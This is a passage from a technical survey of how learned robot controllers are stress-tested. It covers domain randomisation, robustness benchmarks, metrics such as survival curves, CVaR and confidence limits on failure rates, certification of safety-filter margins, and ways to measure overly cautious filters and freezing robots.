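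The other experiment used domain randomisation, with a new pole length, pole mass and cart mass drawn from a low, medium or high range. The pole-length setting, nominally 0.5, varied from 0.3 to 0.7 in the low range, 0.1 to 1.0 in the medium range and 0.1 to 3.0 in the high range. The cart's mass, nominally 1 kg, went up to 1.3 kg in the low range, 2 kg in the medium and 4 kg in the high. The table gives the average root-mean-square errors, where lower is better.

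| Test | PPO without randomisation | Low range | Medium range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal condition | 0.179 | 0.148 | 0.160 | 0.276 |
| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| Observation and action noise | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Tap force | 20.58 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 1.51 |

The fall from 17.27 to 0.18 is dramatic, but it isn't evidence that the controller can handle unfamiliar machines. Multiplying the parameters by 1.5 gives a pole-length setting of 0.75 and a cart mass of 1.5 kg, which lie inside the medium and high ranges. Only the controller trained on the low range faced a machine outside its training range, and its error was still 11.38. At eight times the nominal parameters, the machine lies outside every range, and even the high range only roughly halved the error. (PPO's error is smaller there than at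 1.5 times, which may only reflect how slowly such a heavy machine moves.)

The tap result is more impressive because none of these controllers was trained with taps. Training on different machines cut the error under taps, a quite different kind of disturbance, from 20.58 to 1.51. The high range raised the average error in the nominal condition from 0.179 to 0.276, but the results varied enough that this difference may not mean much.

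### Why the two experiments disagree

A simpler system shows why noise and varied parameters can have different effects. Suppose the state is a single number x, which the controller reads perfectly, and that the controller applies a force u = −kx. If the system follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t), then

x(t+1) = (a − bk)x(t) + w(t).

The system is stable if a − bk lies between −1 and 1. The noise w is added from outside, so it does not affect this condition. With a quadratic cost, the best k does not depend on the noise's strength either. Training with more noise leads to the same k, but k is harder to find because the rewards vary more from one episode to the next.

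A change in motor strength alters b, so it affects stability directly. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 2, the factor a − bk is −0.8 and errors shrink. If the motor is 20% stronger, the factor becomes −1.2 and errors grow. Training with motors of different strengths will lead to a smaller k, because errors will grow in some episodes when k = 2.

Venkataraman and Seiler found this difference in Doyle's example. The margins shrank as they added more noise to the system's motion, which they expected one might try as a way to improve robustness. More noise makes the best estimator rely less on its model and react more sharply to each sensor reading. Multiplying the controller's command by a random factor in training increased the margins instead. They tried ranges from zero to 50% in either direction, repeating the search 100 times at each level, and the average cost rose along with the robustness.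 The same happened with the flexible aircraft.

This probably explains part of what Glossop and colleagues saw. Their noise made learning harder but, unlike domain randomisation, did not require a controller that could cope with a different machine. A controller with a larger stability margin might also recover better from a tap. Training on poles of different lengths may help too, because they fall in different ways and so give the controller practice in recovering from a wider variety of states.

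But there are reasons for caution. The cart-pole controllers could read the full state, whereas the margins in Doyle's example shrink because the state has to be estimated. Glossop and colleagues also scored their noise experiment differently from their randomisation experiment. They suggest that the high range may have succeeded instead because its variety aids learning in general. To decide between these explanations, one could measure how much stronger or weaker the motor can become before each controller from the two experiments fails.

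Domain randomisation was also much less successful on the quadrotor. During training, PPO with randomised parameters never got its error as low as ordinary PPO did, and in the tests it had a clear advantage only when the drone was unusually light. Glossop and colleagues suspect that the parameter ranges are harder to choose for more complex tasks. Training on many different drones helps little if the controller can't learn to fly the nominal one well.

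### Tests on more complex robots

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, including some with walking robots, robot arms and teams of controllers. The tester can disturb the observations, the actions, the rewards or the robot and its surroundings, at every step or occasionally.

One experiment added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of controllers trained with PPO and SAC to run HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and PPO degraded most when the noise appeared only after training.

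This result differs from the finding of Glossop and colleagues that training with noise mostly hurts, possibly because the tasks are very different. A running robot can choose between many gaits, some of which may depend less on exact timing, and noise in training could steer the learner towards those. The cart-pole offers less choice, because the controller has to balance the pole in much the same way with or without noise. This explanation would account for both results, but nobody has tested it in these experiments.

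Other experiments in the benchmark show similarly mixed effects. Among algorithms that also try to respect safety limits, CRPO deteriorated quickly when Gu and colleagues disturbed its actions or safety signal, while PCRPO did better with the disturbances than without them. Both algorithms were trained with the disturbances present. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing conditions, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant.

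Gu and colleagues also compared random noise with disturbances chosen by a large language model. The model received the current state and reward of a four-legged robot and returned a falsified state for the controller to act on. Its disturbances reduced PPO's performance more than uniform random noise between the same limits of 0.2 and 0.8. Disturbing the robot every 100 steps also reduced performance more than disturbing it every 500 steps. So even for one controller and one range of magnitudes, tolerance depends on how the disturbance is chosen and how often it occurs.

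### Learned controllers against a classical one

The experiments so far mostly compare learned controllers with each other, but Agyei and colleagues compared four of them with a classical controller called LQI, which responds in proportion to the state and to the accumulated tracking error. They trained the learned controllers with PPO, DDPG, TD3 and TD-MPC2. DDPG learns to predict the long-term reward of each action and adjusts the controller to increase it. TD3 refines DDPG by using two such predictions to avoid overestimates, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the system and plans with it. All four controllers received the same information as LQI and learned from a reward equal to the negative of LQI's cost.

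LQI had the largest gain margin on all three simulated systems, meaning that it tolerated the greatest increase in the strength of its response before becoming unstable. On a system of two masses joined by a spring, its gain margin was 21.15 dB, a factor of about 11. The learned controllers' margins ranged from 1.43 to 2.85 dB, so strengthening their responses by 18% to 39% would have made them unstable. These margins are far larger than those in Doyle's example, but a machine could plausibly differ from its model by 18% to 39%.

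The ranking changed for delays. On the same system, LQI tolerated only 0.17 s, while the learned controllers tolerated between 0.25 and 0.52 s. But LQI tolerated the longest delays on the other two systems, a chemical reactor and an underwater vehicle.

All the controllers remained stable when Agyei and colleagues added a moderate step disturbance and moderate sensor noise. On the reactor, TD3 returned to within 2% of the target in about 3.5 s, compared with 6 s for LQI. On the underwater vehicle, the squared tracking error rose by no more than about 12% for any controller. But the learned controllers moved the rudder far more. PPO's total rudder movement, for example, rose from 11.1 to 142.9 on the study's scale, while LQI's rose from 10.0 to 12.4. On a real vehicle, that much movement could wear out the rudder mechanism even though the tracking looks robust.

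Agyei and colleagues also gave the underwater vehicle a harder test. They asked for a larger turn, limited the rudder's angle and speed, and added a step disturbance, sensor noise and a lag that was missing from the model. LQI went into growing oscillations. The four learned controllers had not trained for these conditions but all stayed stable, although they overshot the target by 20% to 58%.

LQI probably failed largely because of windup. When the rudder reaches its limit, the tracking error persists and LQI keeps accumulating it, so it later overcorrects. Agyei and colleagues did not add any of the standard safeguards against this. They also used the same cost weights for LQI on every system instead of tuning it for each one. They caution against reading the result as a victory over control methods designed for robustness, which they did not test.

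The result is still informative about inherent robustness, because LQI had the best gain margin on this vehicle in the nominal condition but was the only controller to fail the combined test. A gain margin measures how well a controller copes with a change in the strength of its response, and is a poor guide to what happens once the rudder reaches its limits.

For each algorithm, Agyei and colleagues report the best of five training runs, selected by reward. This shows what the algorithm can achieve, but a typical run might do worse. For the underwater vehicle, they also give averages over all five runs, but only for undisturbed performance. This omission matters because controllers with similar rewards had very different margins in the flexible-aircraft example.

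Finally, they transferred controllers trained on a simplified simulation to a real 27 g drone. All five controllers followed a sequence of height changes between 0 and 1 m. They worked the motors harder than in simulation and generally responded more slowly; TD-MPC2's rise time, for example, increased from 0.21 to 0.80 s. The controllers were therefore robust enough to handle the differences between that simulation and that drone. The flights tested only height control and did not increase the disturbance to the point where a controller failed, so they do not show how much more any of the controllers could have withstood.

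## Which numbers describe how robust a controller is?

To compare controllers after a sweep, a tester has to condense hundreds or thousands of episodes into a few numbers. The choice of numbers can decide which controller looks more robust. In an invented example, a tester compares two cart-pole controllers by pushing the pole at six strengths. Each controller runs for 100 episodes at each strength and 100 more without a push. One controller fails abruptly at around 4 N, while the other becomes a little less reliable with every extra newton.

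| Push (N) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt controller, survival (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 52 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradual controller, survival (%) | 100 | 94 | 88 | 76 | 60 | 44 | 28 |

An episode scores 0 if the pole falls. If the pole stays up, the abrupt controller, which keeps the cart close to its target, scores 100, and the gradual one, which lets the cart drift, scores 80. Of eight reasonable summaries of these results, four favor the abrupt controller and four favor the gradual one.

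| Summary | Abrupt | Gradual | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at 4 N | 52 | 48 | Abrupt |
| Survival at 4 N | 52% | 60% | Gradual |
| Push at which survival falls to 95% | 3.0 N | 0.8 N | Abrupt |
| Push at which survival falls to 50% | 4.0 N | 4.6 N | Gradual |
| Average survival, 1 to 3 N | 98.7% | 86.0% | Abrupt |
| Average survival, 1 to 6 N | 58.7% | 65.0% | Gradual |
| Lowest survival, 1 to 6 N | 0% | 28% | Gradual |
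| Average score of the worst 20 episodes at 3 N | 80 | 0 | Abrupt |

### Mean return

The return is the total reward from one episode. The mean return at magnitude m is

R̄(m) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R₁ to R_N are the returns of the N episodes at that magnitude. It registers any loss of performance, including a drifting cart that never drops its pole. But a mean of 50 could come from a controller that does a mediocre job every time or from one that does perfectly in half of its episodes and falls in the rest.

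Returns from tasks with different rewards also need a common scale. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark for robust learning algorithms, use

S = 100 (R̄ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are fixed for each task. For the simulated runner HalfCheetah, they are the returns of a random controller and an expert one, −280 and 12,135. On this scale, algorithms designed for robustness led standard ones by 10.3 points under the smallest changes to the system and by 5.1 points under the largest. A point does not mean the same thing on every task, though. On some tasks the upper reference is the best possible reward, and on others it is what one particular algorithm achieved in the nominal condition.

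### Survival

Survival at a given disturbance magnitude is the share of episodes without a failure, and the survival curve plots this share against magnitude. Banuş and colleagues use survival as their primary outcome because the controllers they compare have different objectives. Survival is defined the same way for learned and model-based controllers and does not depend on what a controller was trained to maximise.

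But a robot that survives a disturbance has not necessarily returned to its commanded motion, as Banuş and colleagues point out. Survival also doesn't show how much a safety filter contributed. Measuring that requires an intervention rate.

Failure can include more than falls. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as failed if the controller does not complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget. One controller trained with PPO to drive a simulated car completed its task in all 10,000 undisturbed episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of them.

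### The magnitude at 50% survival

A survival threshold reduces the curve to one magnitude. Banuş and colleagues report c50, the push at which survival falls to 50%. The grid rarely contains that exact push, so they draw a straight line between the two tested magnitudes on either side of it. If survival is s₁ at magnitude m₁ and s₂ at the next magnitude m₂, then

c50 = m₁ + (m₂ − m₁)(s₁ − 50) / (s₁ − s₂).

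For the gradual controller in the example, 60% at 4 N and 44% at 5 N give 4 + 10/16, or about 4.6 N.

The threshold, c50, has the advantage of a physical unit. The learned controller of Banuş and colleagues had a c50 of 4.19 m/s for leftward pushes and 3.80 m/s for rightward ones, compared with 2.26 and 1.96 m/s for a model-based controller. If a curve crosses 50% more than once, they use the first downward crossing, and the full curve still shows the later ones.

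Some curves never fall to 50% within the grid. Under backward pushes, for example, the learned controller's survival was still 70.3% at 5 m/s. Banuş and colleagues treat the threshold in such cases as right-censored, meaning that it is known only to lie above the strongest push in the grid. Averaging it in as exactly 5 m/s would understate the robustness of the best controllers.

Few engineers would accept a machine that falls half the time, so the 50% level is mainly useful for comparisons. In the example, the order reverses at 95%. Before seeing the curves, a tester should choose a level that suits the application.

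### Averages over the grid

The grid average gives every tested condition equal weight. For the six directions d and ten magnitudes j that Banuş and colleagues tested, it is

G = (1/60) Σ_d Σ_j s(d, j)

where s(d, j) is the survival rate. It equals the chance of surviving a push picked at random from the grid. Their learned controller averaged 77.3%, a learned controller that commands the joints directly averaged 54.0%, and the model-based controller 50.4%.

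Banuş and colleagues treat this average as a secondary figure because it depends on the chosen grid. Their controller survived every push of up to 2 m/s, so the four smallest magnitudes contribute 40 of the average's 77.3 percentage points. The average would have been 100% if the grid had stopped at 2 m/s, and it is about 62% over the six larger magnitudes alone.

An average over directions can also hide opposite effects. Banuş and colleagues trained a version of their controller that could not adjust where the robot places its feet. Its grid average was 10.8 points lower, and its c50 fell by 1.19 m/s for leftward pushes but rose by 0.31 m/s for downward ones. The grid average of another version, with a fixed stride rate, fell by only 1.1 points, although its c50 for upward pushes fell by 0.62 m/s.

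A benchmark with many tasks needs a rule for weighting them. Chen and colleagues use 220 test conditions. Among those for algorithms that learn by interacting with the system, 24 involve the one-legged Hopper and only 8 involve a robot arm called FetchReach, so a plain average would give Hopper three times the weight. Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging first within each type of change, then within each task, and finally across tasks.

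The area under the survival curve, ∫ s(m) dm, is closely related to the average but has the units of the disturbance. If every episode has a breaking point, below which the controller survives and above which it fails, the area under the complete curve is the average breaking point. Joining the points in the example with straight lines gives 4.0 N for the abrupt controller. For the gradual controller, the area up to 6 N is 4.3 N, but 28% of its episodes have breaking points above 6 N, so its true average is higher.

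### The worst case and the worst share

An engineer who has to guarantee performance may care only about the score under the worst disturbance, min R̄(w) over all disturbances w in the permitted set. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite, defines robust reinforcement learning as the search for controllers with the best worst-case performance. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) estimates worst-case performance by running each controller on a uniform grid of physical parameters, such as friction and mass, and taking the lowest score.

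The minimum over a grid of test conditions depends on a single grid point, which may be an extreme one. For example, the parameter range for a simulated four-legged "ant" included almost zero mass and friction, which made its motion rather chaotic. Chance also lowers the observed minimum. If a controller has a 95% chance of surviving a push in each of 60 conditions, and a tester runs 100 episodes per condition, there is about a 50% chance that the lowest observed survival rate will be 89% or less.

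Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adopted it from finance and define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where X is the return and VaR_α(X) is its α-quantile, the value that separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. CVaR is the average outcome within that worst share. (If many episodes tie at the quantile, the formula includes all of them, so it is safer to average exactly the worst share.) *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the same measure to compare controllers trained with different rewards.

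With α = 20% and 100 episodes, CVaR is the average of the 20 lowest scores. At 3 N, the abrupt controller's 20 lowest scores are 4 falls, which score 0, and 16 scores of 100, so its CVaR is 80. The gradual controller fell 24 times, so its CVaR is 0. At 4 N, both controllers fell more than 20 times, so both have a CVaR of 0. A smaller α focuses on rarer outcomes but averages fewer episodes, only five of the 100 at α = 5%.

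### Reproducibility

Another group of measures describes how much the return varies when the same controller repeats the same task. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, call a controller reproducible if it varies little. They measure the variation by the median absolute deviation,

MAD = median(|R_i − median(R)|)

or by the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. To weigh performance against variation, they propose the lower confidence bound LCB = P − aσ, where P is the mean return, σ is the MAD and a is a weight chosen by the user.

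The test used a simulated ant with random starting states. Controllers trained with SAC had a mean return of about 7,269 and a MAD of 1.70, which is only 0.02% of that return. Evolution strategies, which improve a controller by trying many slightly altered copies of it, gave a lower mean of 5,306 and a MAD of 0.31. The controllers from evolution strategies had the higher LCB at a weight of 2,000, but this holds only for weights above about 1,400. SAC varied more when the actions were noisy, with a MAD of 119.

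The MAD can also miss rare failures. Flageat and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the other 15%. If the good breakfasts are all about equally good, both the MAD and the IQR will be close to zero, because the burnt ones make up less than a quarter of the total. The CVaR for the worst 15% would average only the burnt breakfasts. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure because the IQR cuts off the tails of the distribution, while CVaR describes the lower tail.

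### How certain is a failure rate?

Glossop and colleagues ran 25 episodes at each magnitude. Suppose a controller survives all 25. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^25. This chance falls to 5% when p is 11.3%, so at 95% confidence the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 11%. For n episodes without a failure, the limit is

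p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, gives 95% upper confidence limits on the failure rate of a controller that has not failed in testing: 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and estimating much rarer failures usually requires a search that targets them.

If some episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a similar limit. The limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed equals a chosen error probability. GS and colleagues use this method to decide whether to accept a controller whose inner workings are secret. They run 10,000 episodes at each noise setting and accept the controller at that setting if the upper limit on its failure rate is at most 5%.

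All the limits on the grid must also hold at once with 90% confidence. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% error by the nine noise settings, so each limit may be wrong with a probability of only 1.1%. This correction can change whether a controller passes. One controller, trained to respect the simulated car's safety budget, failed 4.60% of undisturbed episodes and was rejected because its corrected limit was 5.10%. Without the correction, the limit would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

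Limits on the mean return can be much looser. In another task, a controller averaged 26.45 points over 10,000 episodes, but the guaranteed minimum for its true mean was −273.54. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that returns lie within a known range. The 300-point gap suggests they assumed a range of about 20,000 points, far wider than the range of returns the controller usually earned.

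Detecting a difference between two controllers can take hundreds of trials. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per controller. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes two controllers that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts at a pancake task. Despite the gap of almost 19 percentage points, it estimates an 11% probability that the second controller is better. In the invented sweep, the 8-point difference at 4 N has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 22 points, so it could be due to chance.

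All these calculations assume that episodes are independent. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Independence is harder to achieve on a real robot, where trials may share an operator, a set-up or one continuous period of operation.

### Episodes and training seeds

Running more episodes makes the estimate for one trained controller more precise, but it does not show what another training run would produce. GS and colleagues trained each controller from a single random seed, so the limits they report apply to those controllers and not to the algorithms that produced them.

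Banuş and colleagues separate variation between training runs from variation between episodes. The grid averages of the three controllers that command the joints directly had a standard deviation of 5.55 percentage points. Each average came from 6,000 episodes, so chance variation between episodes would contribute a standard deviation of at most about 0.65 points. Almost all of the variation must therefore come from training. The standard deviation for their own controllers was only 1.15 points, although three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation accurately. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

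The choice of summary statistic also affects how large the variation between controllers looks. The survival rates of the three controllers differed most for leftward pushes of 4 m/s, yet their c50 values in that direction ranged only from 3.95 to 4.26 m/s. Where the survival curve is steep, a small shift in c50 produces a large change in survival.

A company that wants to deploy one particular controller needs to test it over many episodes, while a researcher who wants to recommend an algorithm needs many training runs. Chen and colleagues, for example, use five training seeds and run 20 episodes per condition for each, which gives 100 episodes per condition but only five independent samples of what the algorithm produces.

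### Certifying a margin while the data arrive

The Clopper–Pearson method requires the tester to fix the number of episodes in advance. A tester who checks the result after every episode and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses e-values, a form of evidence that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

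Their method adjusts a safety filter during operation. The filter relies on a safety certificate h, which is zero or positive in the safe region. At each step, it uses a model to predict the next state and changes the proposed action as little as possible to satisfy

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how fast h may fall. The quantity c is an allowance for errors in the model. Trakas and colleagues call it a robustness margin, but it differs from the margin that a disturbance sweep measures. A sweep finds the largest disturbance a controller can withstand, whereas c is the error that the filter prepares for.

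To avoid needless caution, the method looks for the smallest adequate allowance:

1. The filter starts with a large allowance that is known to be safe. The engineer also lists some smaller candidates.
2. After each step, the method calculates the barrier loss, which is how far h fell below the model's prediction. If h was at least as high as predicted, the loss is zero.
3. For each candidate c, the method tests the hypothesis that the loss exceeds c with a probability of at least α at every step. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. After each step, the method multiplies it by 1 + λ(α − Z), where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded c and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how strongly the evidence reacts.
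4. When the evidence reaches 1/δ, the method certifies the candidate.

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. For δ = 0.05 the evidence must reach 20, which takes 62 steps in a row without an exceedance. A single exceedance sets the test back by about 12 steps.

If the hypothesis is true, the factor averages at most 1, so the evidence against the hypothesis is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, even if the experimenter can stop the test at any time. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson method, this argument does not require independent observations.

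A larger λ speeds up certification, but each exceedance then reduces the evidence more. At the maximum λ, about 1.11 in this example, 29 steps without an exceedance are enough for certification, but a single exceedance permanently reduces the evidence to zero. Trakas and colleagues therefore average the evidence over several values of λ. They also need no Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates, because a larger allowance always has at least as much evidence in its favour as a smaller one.

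A certificate shows only that the risk of an exceedance was below α at some point during the test. The risk may have grown since, because the robot has moved or the disturbances have changed, so the method calculates an upper bound on this growth before using a certified allowance. The allowance qualifies if α plus the bound is no more than α₀, the highest risk the engineer accepts. The filter uses the smallest allowance that qualifies and returns to the large one if none does. New tests start at regular intervals to keep the certificates current.

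For the guarantee to hold, the engineer must know an allowance that the loss never exceeds and that always leaves the filter a permissible action. The engineer must also know how fast the risk can grow as the state, the action and the disturbances change.

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs per setting and α₀ = 30%. The estimated risk never exceeded 30%. With two existing methods, which control only how often exceedances occur on average over time, it exceeded 30% at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs.

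The gain depended on how tightly the growth in risk could be bounded. At one setting, the version with the tightest bounds cut the average allowance to 52% of the safe allowance and the average mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. With the simplest bounds, the average allowance was 97% of the safe allowance and the mission time did not improve. The tighter bounds used details of the obstacles and disturbances that may be hard to obtain for a real robot.

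The smaller allowance also let h fall faster than permitted at 7.4% of steps in the faster runs, compared with none under the safe allowance. Such a violation need not cause a collision, but Trakas and colleagues' bound on the chance of leaving the safe region over a whole run is weak at this setting. It reaches 100% only five steps after the filter could first use a smaller allowance. A useful bound would require a much lower α₀, and certifying a lower risk takes more data.

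## How is excessive caution measured?

A safety filter designed for larger errors than can occur slows a robot down without making it any safer. Survival rates do not measure this loss, as the example of the still cart-pole controller showed. To measure it, a tester has to compare the controller's caution with the caution the disturbances require.

### How much caution is necessary?

The reference point is the robust invariant set, the states from which some controller can stay safe under the worst disturbances. Li and colleagues define it through a safety value

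V*(x) = max over controllers, min over disturbances, min over time of h(x(t))

where x is the starting state and h ≥ 0 means that a state satisfies the safety constraint. V* measures how close the best controller comes to violating the constraint when the disturbances are as bad as possible. The robust invariant set contains every state with V* ≥ 0. From any other state, the worst disturbances eventually cause a violation whatever the controller does.

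The simplest example is a mass that slides along a line. If we take the units to be metres and seconds, its position must stay between −2 and 2 m and its speed must not exceed 2 m/s. The controller can accelerate the mass by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, and a disturbance can add up to 0.5 m/s².

Suppose the mass is moving towards a limit at speed v. Without disturbances, it can stop within a distance of v²/2. The worst disturbance halves its deceleration, so it needs v². At 1 m/s, it then has to start braking 1 m before the limit instead of 0.5 m. The mass can stay safe from five sixths of the permitted combinations of position and speed without disturbances, but from only two thirds with them.

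The mass now starts from rest at −2 m and comes to rest at 2 m. Three controllers accelerate at 1 m/s² and then brake as late as their assumptions permit. Their travel times with no actual disturbance are as follows.

| Disturbance the controller allows for | Braking it relies on | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 m/s² | 4.0 s |
| 0.5 m/s² (the true maximum) | 0.5 m/s² | 4.9 s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 6.9 s |

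The fastest controller overshoots the limit if a disturbance pushes the mass forwards while it brakes. Preventing this takes 0.9 s, which is necessary caution. The slowest controller takes another 2.0 s to guard against disturbances that cannot occur, and only this 2.0 s counts as conservativeness.

Calculating the set exactly is infeasible for most robots because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Li and colleagues approximate the set with neural networks. Their results also suggest that necessary caution can have little effect on reward. On a cart-pole whose pole had to stay within 0.2 rad of upright, their controller kept to the limit under the worst pushes that a learned adversary could find. Without pushes, it received about as much reward as two methods that do not account for disturbances. Both of those methods violated the limit substantially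 under the adversary's pushes.

### The freezing robot

Mobile robots in crowds are the standard example of a controller that is safe because it stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) describe this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. A frozen robot has a perfect collision record, but most of its caution is avoidable because a feasible path typically exists, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

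People make room for one another and for a robot. A planner that does not model this cooperation prepares for a worse disturbance than it faces, and may find no gap in a dense crowd. Another explanation is that the predictions are pessimistic, so the areas where pedestrians might go combine to block every path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes this as an "uncertainty explosion", but adds that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. Trautman and Krause likewise found that uncertainty in the predictions has little to do with it.

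A tester could raise the crowd density and record when the robot stops, but this would detect excessive caution late. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which robots did not freeze until there were 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance worsened threefold as density rose from 0.2 to 0.55. It treats a self-driving car creeping across a junction as a milder form of the same problem.

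*Frozone* (2020) counts indefinite oscillation as a standstill, but a test for zero speed would miss it. Checking whether the robot has moved closer to its goal over the last several seconds would detect both stopped and oscillating robots.

### Lost performance, travel time and timeouts

The loss of nominal performance is the gap between a controller's score without disturbances and that of a reference controller. It is easy to measure, but it depends on the choice of reference. A fair reference has to withstand the same disturbances as the controller under test. The slowest controller in the table is 2.9 s slower than the fastest, but 0.9 s of that is needed to withstand the disturbances. Even with a fair reference, the loss may not come from caution, since a controller that keeps missing its target is also slow.

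Time to goal measures the loss in seconds, but averaging it only over successful trials favors robots that freeze. Suppose one robot reaches its goal in all 100 trials, taking 10 s in the 50 easy ones and 30 s in the 50 crowded ones. A second robot takes 12 s in the easy trials and freezes in the crowded ones. The first robot's average arrival time is 20 s and the second's is 12 s, so the robot that freezes looks faster. If trials end after 60 s and the tester counts each frozen trial as 60 s, the second robot's average rises to 36 s.

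The share of trials that time out identifies such robots directly, but it depends on the time limit. The slowest controller in the table would always time out with a 5 s limit and never with a 7 s limit. A tester should therefore report both the share of timeouts and the times of the trials that finished.

### How often and how strongly a filter intervenes

If the controller has a safety filter, the tester can also record the intervention rate, which is the share of steps at which the filter changes the proposed action. A high rate may mean that the filter is too cautious or that the controller often proposes unsafe actions. An overly cautious controller that hardly moves would have a rate near zero.

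Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, show how the rate can be misleading. In their simulation, a wheeled robot steers around ten obstacles to a goal. The filter keeps the robot's distance to each obstacle above the braking distance mv²/(2F), where m is its mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. They changed the mass and the forces after training and updated the filter to match.

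The filter intervened more often when the brakes were weaker. Cutting the braking force F from 2 to 0.5, for example, lengthens the braking distance from 0.25 to 1 at unit mass and speed. Stolz and colleagues call the resulting filter more conservative, but this caution is necessary because the robot needs the extra distance to stop. When they kept the old filter, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes and heavy robots. Making the robot lighter also raised the intervention rate, but the robot reached its goal about as often or more often.

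The intervention rate treats a slight nudge and an emergency stop alike. To measure the size of the interventions, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, add up the squared differences

J = Σ ‖u(t) − û(t)‖²

where û(t) is the action the controller proposes and u(t) the one the filter applies. They simulated a drone that had to pass two spherical obstacles, starting from 100 different states. A conventional filter, which makes the smallest safe correction at each step, had an average J of 200.5. A filter that also considers a learned estimate of future corrections had an average of 101.3, and one that plans 15 steps ahead had 83.8. Every flight was safe and reached the goal, so at least half of the conventional filter's intervention was avoidable.

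Small corrections that come too late can add up to a large total. In one flight, the conventional filter accepted the first command, while the learned filter changed it, a correction scored at 0.72. By the end, total intervention (J) was 218.0 for the conventional filter and 93.6 for the learned one. The learned filter also kept the drone at least 0.217 m from the obstacles' safety zones, compared with 0.062 m for the conventional filter. But the first command was permissible, so a measure that counts refusals of safe actions would have penalised the better filter for changing it.

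### The share of safe actions refused

The refusal rate is the share of the controller's safe proposed actions that the filter refuses. An action is safe if the filter's fallback can still keep the machine safe afterwards. Unlike the intervention rate, the refusal rate leaves out justified interventions. It needs to appear with the miss rate, the share of unsafe actions the filter accepts, because a filter that accepts every action has a refusal rate of zero even though it blocks no unsafe actions.

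Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compare filters in this way and examine why they refuse safe actions. The robots plan with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how the latent will change. A filter that reads only the latent cannot distinguish two situations with the same latent. If the compression has discarded information about an obstacle, the same action may be harmless in one situation and dangerous in the other. To stop the dangerous action, the filter must also refuse the harmless one.

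Two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into cells. Each cell contains recorded transitions, meaning an action and its outcome, which are either safe or hazardous. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. An invented example has four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Safe transitions that count towards the overlap |
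|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 40 |

The overlap is 40/100, or 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse cells B and D, including their 40 safe transitions. It can accept A and C, so its lowest possible refusal rate is 40%. The same argument works in general: the filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with that cell's safe transitions, and if it refuses only those cells, its refusal rate equals the overlap.

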